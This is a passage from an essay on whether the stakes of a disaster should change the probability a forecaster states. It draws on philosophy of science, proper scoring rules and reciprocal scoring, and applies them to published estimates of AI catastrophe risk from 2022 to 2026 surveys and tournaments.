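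He also cites an experiment by Bottom and Paese, in which pairs of people haggled over a used truck. Each privately estimated the worst price the other would accept, and these estimates were too optimistic. The opponent never saw them, so participants had no reason to exaggerate. When opponents revealed the real figure, some participants kept believing their own estimates and decided that the opponents were lying. This is good evidence that a person's interests can distort a belief about a price, but indirect evidence that they can distort a probability of disaster.

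However, other research that Harris describes suggests that a desirable outcome can change people's answers without changing their beliefs. People who guess whether they will draw a marked card say "yes" more often when the card would win them something. Windschitl and colleagues offer evidence that these people know their guess is optimistic and still hold a realistic view of the odds.

The orchard experiment with the electric fence is especially hard to interpret. The participants who gave higher estimates were also the ones the farmer had asked for advice, so they may have exaggerated to persuade him. A better test would pay participants a small amount under a proper score for their estimate of the share of yellow trees and tell them that nobody else would see their answer. Someone who still gave a higher estimate for poisonous apples would probably believe it.

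Harris calls the effect a rational response to people's uncertainty about their own estimates. That defence works for a single cautious figure, such as the engineer's river level, but not when the farmer will use a probability to decide about the fence, because he already knows what a poisonous apple would do to his daughter.

### Accepting a hypothesis or giving it a probability

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can draw conclusions without considering how bad a mistake would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is probable enough to accept. That decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner's example is that people should be much surer that a drug is free of a lethal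 dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

The point at which a hypothesis becomes probable enough is an action threshold. If accepting a false hypothesis costs a and rejecting a true one costs b, accepting a hypothesis with probability p is better when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If wrongly accepting the buckles is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, the threshold for accepting them is 90%. If the ratio for the drug is 999, the threshold is 99.9%. With a probability of 99% in each case, the inspector should accept the buckles and reject the drug. Rudner is right that the stakes affect the decision, but they change only the threshold and leave the probability at 99%.

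Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. He pointed out that how bad an error would be depends on what the hypothesis is used for. Suppose a laboratory is 99% sure that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not for inoculating children. If the laboratory had to accept or reject the hypothesis, its decision would be wrong for one of the two uses. If it reports 99%, each user can apply their own threshold. The problem is worse for a scientific law, which bears on many decisions with different stakes.

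People can act on a hypothesis without accepting it as true. They may seem to accept hypotheses all the time because many actions are all or nothing. As Jeffrey remarks, a skater can't arrange to fall only part of the way through the ice. But someone can step onto the ice while thinking there is a 20% chance it will break, if they want to skate enough and don't much mind getting wet.

Jeffrey didn't think his position was fully satisfactory. It requires scientists to have probabilities to report, and he acknowledged that the most influential school of statisticians at the time thought scientists often had no reasonable grounds for assigning any. Scientists with imprecise credences can still follow the spirit of his advice by reporting their whole range of probabilities.

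### Whether choosing a number needs a value judgement

Rudner anticipated the proposal that scientists should just report probabilities. He argued that someone who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. If accepting any hypothesis involves weighing how serious a mistake would be, so does accepting this one.

This argument seems to prove too much. To accept "the probability is 5%", the scientist would first have to decide that this claim was probable enough, which would mean accepting a further claim about that claim's probability, and so on forever. The regress stops only if people can be confident to some degree without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence. But if they can do that, they can do it at the first step, so a forecaster can be 5% confident of a catastrophe without a separate belief about the number 5%.

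Rudner's argument is stronger when applied to writing the number down. A forecaster has to decide when to stop gathering evidence and how precisely to report. If their calculation comes to 5.3%, rounding it to 5% adds only about 0.00001 to the expected Brier penalty, and the stakes can reasonably determine whether another month of research is worthwhile. But wanting to be more careful isn't a reason to raise the forecast. Before doing the research, the forecaster must expect it to leave their credence unchanged on average. If they expected it to raise their credence, they should have raised it already.

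In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas rejects the idea that values play no part when scientists justify their claims. The best argument for Douglas's view is that many small choices go into producing a number. Suppose a pathologist examines 100 tissue samples, of which five are clearly cancerous and ten are borderline. Counting all the borderline samples as cancerous gives a rate of 15%, and counting none of them gives 5%. A pathologist who fears missing a cancer may count them all.

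Jeffrey's answer also applies at this level. If each borderline sample has a 30% chance of being cancerous, the expected rate is 8%, and calculating it doesn't require weighing the harm of cancer. In practice, no one can do this for every assumption in a large study, so some choices will remain, and the people who make them may be influenced by which mistake they fear. Douglas's view is hard to refute as a description of what real scientists can achieve. But that doesn't make the harm evidence, and a reader who learns that the pathologist counted every doubtful sample as cancerous has good reason to adjust the figure downwards.

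In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her case concerns the form in which they have to report. If a questionnaire offers only two boxes, 1% and 10%, a forecaster whose credence is 5% has to misstate it. Ticking 1% has the lower expected loss under the Brier rule, but ticking 10% does under the logarithmic rule, which gives more weight to decisions with low probability thresholds. The choice of box therefore depends on which decisions matter most.

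That is a value judgement, and the stakes can properly settle it. But it arises because the questionnaire is too coarse, and a box for writing in any number would remove it. Steele also appeals to the difference between private and public decisions. Announcing a probability to a government is an act with consequences, and an adviser may have moral reasons for how they announce it. Those reasons apply to the announcement, not to the credence itself, because the adviser can have a credence of 5% without telling anyone.

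### Beliefs that vary with the stakes

Someone could also hold that stakes affect rational credence directly. Armendt (2018) gives an example in *Deliberation and Pragmatic Belief*. A student asks you which part of a famous paper by Frank Ramsey contains the example about yellow toadstools, and you say it's in the last section. Then a radio station offers you a fabulous overseas trip for answering the same question, and you start to wonder whether it came earlier.

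Armendt calls a belief *stake-sensitive* if the same lasting state of mind yields different degrees of confidence depending on what the person thinks is at stake. This differs from changing your mind because you have learned something. He distinguishes the size of the stakes, as in the radio quiz, from their shape, meaning how much better or worse it would be for the belief to be true than false. A stake-sensitive belief would have a set of fair betting prices rather than a single one, and the stakes would determine which applied.

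The usual theory of credence does not allow stakes to change the credence itself. It goes back to Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who measured a person's confidence by the odds at which the person would bet, and it assumes that those odds are the same for a bet of any size. Armendt examined that assumption in an earlier paper on "stake-invariant" belief and left open whether to adopt it. He suspects that people sometimes have stake-sensitive beliefs, but thinks that their beliefs often become stake-sensitive in irrational ways. In the quiz example, a sensible person might use the extra time to search their memory, which would be ordinary thinking about evidence.

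Armendt allows one possible exception, for beliefs about your own future choices. In one puzzle, a man learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, based on a reliable prediction of where he will be. Whenever he leans towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death will be there, so the other city looks better. Under plausible assumptions, he ends up thinking that he is equally likely to go to either city. Before he reaches that point, his confidence that he will go to Aleppo rises and falls with how good Aleppo looks, and Armendt sees nothing irrational in that.

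The value of an option is evidence about whether people will choose it, because they tend to do what looks best to them. But an earthquake isn't more likely because it would be terrible. When people could prevent a disaster, the harm it would do can be indirect evidence, usually that the disaster is less likely. A forecaster who learns how bad an accident at a chemical plant would be might lower their forecast from 5% to 4% because they expect the operators to be more careful. Anyone with the same information should make a similar adjustment, even if they have nothing to lose.

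In another approach, high stakes make a credence less precise but don't raise it. *Upping the Stakes and the Preface Paradox* represents a person's belief by a buying price and a selling price for each size of bet. The gap between the two prices widens when the evidence is poor relative to the stake. Someone might buy or sell a one-dollar bet on the catastrophe at 5 cents, but for a million-dollar bet they might pay at most 1 cent per dollar and sell for at least 20 cents per dollar. That resembles an imprecise credence of 1% to 20%, and it gives the person no more reason to report 20% than 1%.

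A separate debate concerns knowledge. Baumann's *What's a(t) stake?* discusses the view that whether someone knows something can depend on their practical stakes. On this view, a nurse who is 99% sure that a drug is harmless might count as knowing it when the worst risk is a rash but not when the worst risk is death. She can be 99% sure in both cases, so the view doesn't require stakes to change credences.

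### Attitudes to epistemic risk

*Epistemic risk* is the risk that a belief will turn out to be inaccurate, apart from any practical harm this does. Boris Babic's *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* (2019) and Richard Pettigrew's *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022) connect people's attitudes to this risk with the credences they start from before they have much evidence. On such a view, two reasonable people with the same evidence can reach different probabilities because one was more willing to risk a large error.

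For example, a very cautious person with no evidence at all might choose the credence with the smallest worst-case penalty. Under the Brier rule this is 50%. Someone who thinks missing a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm might seem bound to start higher. But suppose they measure inaccuracy by the lopsided proper rule described earlier, with a maximum penalty of 3 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. The worst case is smallest where the two penalties are equal:

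$$3(1-r)^4 = 6r^2 - 8r^3 + 3r^4$$

The solution is r = 1 − (1/4)^(1/3), which lowers the cautious starting credence from 50% to about 37%. At 50%, this rule gives a penalty of 0.19 if the event happens but 0.69 if it doesn't, so a person who wants to limit the worst case chooses a lower credence.

The difference can remain after both people receive the same evidence. If that evidence divides their odds by 19, the person who started at 50% ends up at 5% and the one who started at 37% ends up at 3%. So if these philosophers are right, attitudes to error can affect a credence. But those attitudes don't systematically push it towards the more harmful outcome, and the calculation doesn't include the harm L.

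### One event and two decisions

The main objection to letting stakes set a credence is that one event can matter to several decisions at once. Suppose a hospital and a concert promoter both ask the forecaster about the same catastrophe. The hospital should prepare if the probability is above 1%, and the promoter should cancel if it is above 10%. If the forecaster's credence is 5%, she can tell them both 5%, and the hospital will prepare while the promoter goes ahead with the concert, as each should. If her credence depended on the stakes, she might have to believe 20% when thinking about the hospital and 5% when thinking about the concert, and she would have no single probability to give a third person who just wanted to know how likely the catastrophe was.

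A forecaster whose credence depends on the stakes can also lose money for certain. Suppose they give a catastrophe a probability of 20% when the stakes are high and 5% when they are low. They pay 200 dollars for one large contract that provides 1,000 dollars of cover against the catastrophe, at 20 cents per dollar. They then sell 1,000 separate one-dollar contracts on the same event at 5 cents each and receive 50 dollars. If the catastrophe happens, they collect 1,000 dollars and pay out 1,000. If it doesn't, no contract pays out. They lose 150 dollars either way.

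A defender could reply that the forecaster should stop selling at 5 cents because a thousand small bets add up to a large one. But then the credence depends on how the forecaster groups their bets, which has nothing to do with the catastrophe. The theory with separate buying and selling prices avoids the sure loss in this example, because someone following it would never buy the large contract at 20 cents.

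Views about epistemic risk can also avoid the objection if each person has one fixed attitude to error and applies it to every question about the event. The hospital and the promoter then get the same probability. But in that case, news that the catastrophe would be ten times as harmful gives the forecaster no reason to change their credence, unless the news is also evidence about whether the catastrophe will happen.

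## What this means for published estimates of AI risk

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from surveys, interviews and essays, and nobody will ever score them. The proof doesn't apply to these forecasts because, without a score, every report has the same expected penalty of zero. A forecaster who believes 5% loses nothing by saying 20% or 1%, though many will still say 5% because they want to be honest.

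A sponsor could score some of these forecasts, such as one about what AI will do by 2030, once the outcome is known. But if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts or benefit from the points, so scoring a question about extinction can only reward low probabilities. People who publish estimates of AI risk also often hope to change what governments and companies do, which violates premise 3. Many have only a range of probabilities in mind, which violates premise 4.

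Concern for reputation can raise or lower the probability a forecaster states. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that stating a high probability that AI leads to disaster, or "p(doom)", seems to have become a way to signal identity and commitment within the AI safety community. But a high number can also be embarrassing. One respondent to *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling odd about answering 65% to questions where they expected reputable colleagues to say only 10%. They gave their true probabilities, and thought the survey was anonymous. Researchers could test whether this embarrassment is common by checking whether the same people give lower numbers under their own names than in anonymous surveys.

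People may shade their estimates in either direction, and a high figure alone doesn't show that anyone has. A published 20% is evidence of upward shading only to the extent that people who shade are more likely to publish it than people who don't, and many people seem to believe numbers that high. Narayanan and Kapoor offer selection as one reason, since people who already think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This could make the average estimate too high even if everyone reports exactly what they believe.

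### Estimates from 2022 to 2026

The best-known attempt to collect careful estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 *superforecasters* and 89 experts, forecast various threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The superforecasters had excellent records on earlier, mostly short-range questions. According to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Extinction here meant AI reducing the world's population below 5,000.

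The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

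*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation*, from February 2026, reports much higher numbers. It covers 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |
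| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 2100 | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Same | 2100 | 10% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
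| Experts, 2026 | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Same | 2050 | 70% |

Much of the variation in this table comes from differences between the events in the second column. The summit's question counts a future in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose control. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe, which could be a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or civilisation-scale harm to things like privacy. The experts in that study gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome by 2030.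 A reader who saw only "10% chance of catastrophe" might wrongly conclude that these experts were more alarmed than those who gave extinction a 3% chance.

The 2026 expert figures also can't show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022, because each figure is conditional on how fast AI advances. Someone who gave both median answers, and thought that progress would be either slow or rapid with equal probability, would have an overall probability of 6%. Someone who thought rapid progress was more likely would be closer to 10%.

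Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. A commenter on the summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and that many had read memos promoting it. According to the survey's write-up, the sample probably leans towards people who had already decided these risks deserve dedicated work. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, more than 100 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

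The last two rows of the table are some evidence against the idea that experts exaggerate AI's dangers in general, because the superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a higher probability than the experts did. The two groups may disagree mainly about how likely a serious accident is to grow into something that kills a tenth of humanity.

The format of the question can change the answer enormously. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample examples of low-probability events and asked for odds instead of percentages. The estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. Few of these people can have formed a considered estimate and then adjusted it because of the stakes. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities,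 so the format probably affects them less, but nobody knows by how much.

Some evidence suggests that people forecast differently when they don't expect to be proved wrong. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when embarrassing feedback is less likely. That would distort the belief itself. The same pattern would also result from shading, where forecasters report a probability they don't hold, or from an honest view that AI will be dangerous only once it is far more capable.

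The questions that have resolved so far don't show which group is right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes at the time of that review. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. This favours the experts on the speed of progress, which is one part of the risk. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

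### Scoring forecasters against each other

Since nobody could check the tournament's forecasts for 2050 and 2100 in time to reward the forecasters, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict each other's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the prize shrinks as the squared distance between a person's forecast and the other team's median grows.

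The hope is that the truth will be the easiest answer to coordinate on. If I expect the other team to research the question carefully and reach the best available answer, my best way to predict their answer is to do the same. In the paper's model, each person cares partly about being right and partly about matching the others, so they submit a weighted average of their own best estimate and the forecast they expect from the others. Because everyone's information is unbiased, each person expects the others' forecast to match their own best estimate, and so submits that estimate.

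When a prize rewards matching another team's median forecast, forecasters who expect that team to disagree with them have a reason to report something other than what they believe. A person who believes 5% but expects the other team's median to be 1% should report 1% if they care only about the prize, and 3% if they care equally about the prize and the truth. Karger and colleagues reply that people wouldn't expect such a bias from a team with a strong record. That is reasonable for questions on which good forecasters usually converge. AI risk is a harder case, because the tournament's two groups argued for months and neither changed the other's views much.

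Forecasters might also coordinate on something easier than the truth. In the paper's example, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the serious modelling, and expects such modelling to lead to the same number, the only stable outcome is for all three to do it.

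Karger and colleagues also consider information that only one person has. Someone who has read an obscure foreign article has reason to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. They suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is about a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. To prevent collusion between friends on opposite teams, they suggest keeping membership anonymous or adding more teams.

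To test reciprocal scoring, researchers asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. They scored one group against the actual outcomes with a Brier-type score, scored a second against the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and told a control group that nobody would score them. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median person scored −0.53 in the first group, −0.52 in the second and −0.34 in the control group. The first two groups also spent about the same time on the questions. On another measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the second group did slightly but significantly worse than the first.

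This study is good evidence that people will make an effort for a reciprocal score and that such scoring needn't harm accuracy on short-range questions. But its participants were scored against the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, whose own prizes depended on the real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this setup differs from two teams predicting each other, and calls for tests in other settings. When two teams predict each other on a question about extinction by 2100, neither team's forecast is tied to an outcome that anyone can check.

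In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. The reciprocal score rewarded those predictions, but the published medians of 0.38% and 3% come from participants' own forecasts. The score therefore gave participants no direct reason to distort their own forecasts or to report them honestly.

The people who best predicted others' forecasts, as measured by reciprocal score, gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the second figure comes from only five people. Hadshar and the Institute think this would justify giving more weight to low estimates if people who predict others well are also more accurate about the distant future, which nobody has yet established. The pattern could also arise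 if people tend to assume that others think as they do, because those who hold the more common view would then get better reciprocal scores whether or not it is correct. Consistent with this, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

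Published results may make future rounds less informative. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the tournament's medians are now an obvious point to coordinate on, so forecasters with a reciprocal incentive could start from 0.38% or 3% and adjust only slightly. Their estimates might then converge even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

Readers can also mistake predictions about other people for predictions about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, the report and announcement for its expert panel, after readers pointed out such an error. The question asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a certain scenario best matched the state of AI. The average expert answered 23%. Someone certain that most of the panel wouldn't choose that scenario could still give this answer, so 23% isn't the probability that the scenario will happen.

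### How many events it takes to expose an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor say that exaggerating small risks barely affects a forecaster's score, so readers can't use scores on other questions to tell who exaggerates and discount their forecasts about AI. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F and G would each need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, before F had a 95% chance of a better score than G.

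Those numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. Each forecaster's score then depends mostly on luck in which events they got and how those turned out, and G's floor has a tiny effect by comparison. Real tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions. In that case, F and G get identical scores on 99% of the events, and only the remaining 1% can separate them.

To see how much this helps, write ε for G's floor of 0.01. On an event with a true probability p below ε, G's extra expected Brier penalty is (ε − p)². The average over all events is

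$$\int_0^{\varepsilon} (\varepsilon-p)^2\,dp = \frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}$$

or about one three-millionth of a point per event. The luck that remains comes mainly from the few very unlikely events that happen, on which G scores better than F by about 2(ε − p). This gives the difference between their scores a variance of about

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon} 4p\,(\varepsilon-p)^2\,dp = \frac{\varepsilon^4}{3}$$

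per event. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, F's expected lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations. With N events, the lead grows in proportion to N and the standard deviation only in proportion to its square root, so

$$N \approx 1.645^2 \times \frac{\varepsilon^4/3}{(\varepsilon^3/3)^2} = \frac{8.1}{\varepsilon^2} \approx 81{,}000$$

Under the logarithmic rule, the average lead and the variance are both about ε²/4, and N is about 10.8/ε², or 108,000. The table compares the two set-ups. Narayanan and Kapoor ignored constant factors, so the figures for different events are somewhat higher than theirs.

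| | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| F's average lead per event | 0.00000033 | 0.000025 |
| Variance per event, different events | 0.078 | 0.5 |
| Variance per event, same events | 0.0000000033 | 0.000025 |
| Forecasts needed from each, different events | 2 trillion | 2 billion |
| Forecasts needed from each, same events | 81,000 | 108,000 |

About 100,000 events are enough under either score. About 1,000 of them would have true probabilities below 1%, and about five of those would happen, whereas G's floor of 1% would imply ten. The comparison depends on this difference, so a few hundred questions are not enough.

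An organiser could reduce the number of questions from 100,000 to about 1,000 by asking only about events with probabilities below 1%. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to events whose true probability is one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance that none of 300 independent events happened would be only about 5%, so seeing none happen would be fairly strong evidence that 1% is too high.

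Forecasts of AI risk cannot yet reach any of these numbers. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions across all its topics, and most have not resolved yet. Questions about AI also tend to depend on the same underlying facts, such as how fast the technology improves, so 300 of them would contain much less information than 300 independent events. And a forecaster who exaggerates the chance of asteroid strikes might not exaggerate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about AI forecasts therefore still holds, although their numbers make scores look much less useful than they are.

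Short records can hide underestimates too. A forecaster who reports one in a million for events that really have a 1% chance will score better than one who honestly reports 1% until one of the events happens, and there is an even chance that none of the first 69 will happen. The logarithmic rule penalizes such reports severely, but only once an event has happened.

### Saying 20%, or saying that 5% is enough

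Suppose two people both believe the probability of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and both want a government to act. One reports 20% because the stakes are huge. The other reports 5% and argues that the stakes justify action at that probability. If the government's threshold for action is 1%, 5% is already enough, and the person who reports 20% invites the government to count the loss twice, once in the forecast and again in the threshold.

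In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI high priority despite their low estimates of its risk. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything. Hadshar and the Institute report that both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters put nuclear risk first for the $50 billion. Most superforecasters thought AI had less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Hadshar and the Institute suggest that the superforecasters saw work on AI as underfunded, so that a little more money or time would do more good there. They could hold that view without raising any of their probabilities.

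Open admissions that an estimate is exaggerated are hard to find in writing about AI, perhaps because admitting it defeats the purpose. The open cases come from other fields, such as the precautionary failure rates that Norstrøm proposed for engineers, and everyone involved can recognise those estimates as cautious. For forecasts of human extinction, the plainest public advice to misreport is the Metaculus user's half-joking suggestion to give the lowest number possible. Unless forecasters say they inflated a number, a reader who accuses them of it is guessing at their motives.

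AI developers have sometimes taken precautions while saying they didn't know whether the danger was real. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, meant to make the model harder to steal and harder to use for developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had crossed the capability threshold at which its own policy required these safeguards. It applied them because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

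In both cases, the company acted on a possibility without claiming it was a fact. Neither published a probability, but a hypothetical one can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is past the danger threshold, and the safeguards are justified at any chance above 1%. The developer should adopt them, and can still truthfully say that the model is probably not dangerous. If it could act only after concluding that the model was dangerous, it would have a reason to overstate its evidence or wait too long.

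Outsiders can infer too much from a precaution. In its 2026 expert survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. The strength of that evidence depends on how sure the company needed to be before withholding a model. A precaution shows only that someone's probability was above their threshold for acting, which may be very low.

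Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to the second speaker. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify measures as drastic as stopping AI development, so the case for action depends entirely on a number that, in their view, has no method behind it. They are right that separating the probability from the stakes doesn't make the probability more reliable, but separating the two does let a critic challenge the 5% without first working out how much of it is alarm. The audience may still interpret the number differently from the speaker. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan bewildered experts when, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

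Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A commenter on their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high. This reply seems correct, at least until Narayanan and Kapoor give a separate argument that restrictions would backfire, which they promise for a later essay.

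Another commenter raised a problem that affects even an honest 5%. Suppose astronomers were sure that humanity would find and deflect any large asteroid on course for Earth. They could truthfully say that the risk of extinction from an asteroid was about zero, but people would still need to deflect any that came. Estimates of AI risk also include guesses about what people will do to prevent a catastrophe, and most are published without those guesses. One person may say 5% because they expect strong regulation, and another because they expect none and think AI is fairly safe without it.

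A government deciding on a precaution needs to know how much it would reduce the risk. If the loss is 100, a precaution that would lower its probability from 5% to 2% is worth up to 3, while one that would leave the probability at 5% is worth nothing, however high the stakes. Karger and colleagues used questions of this kind in the second part of their work on reciprocal scoring. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid-19 as things stood, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or packages of policies. The word "immediately" matters because governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is already bad. Without it, forecasters who allowed for that might predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they thought masks saved lives.
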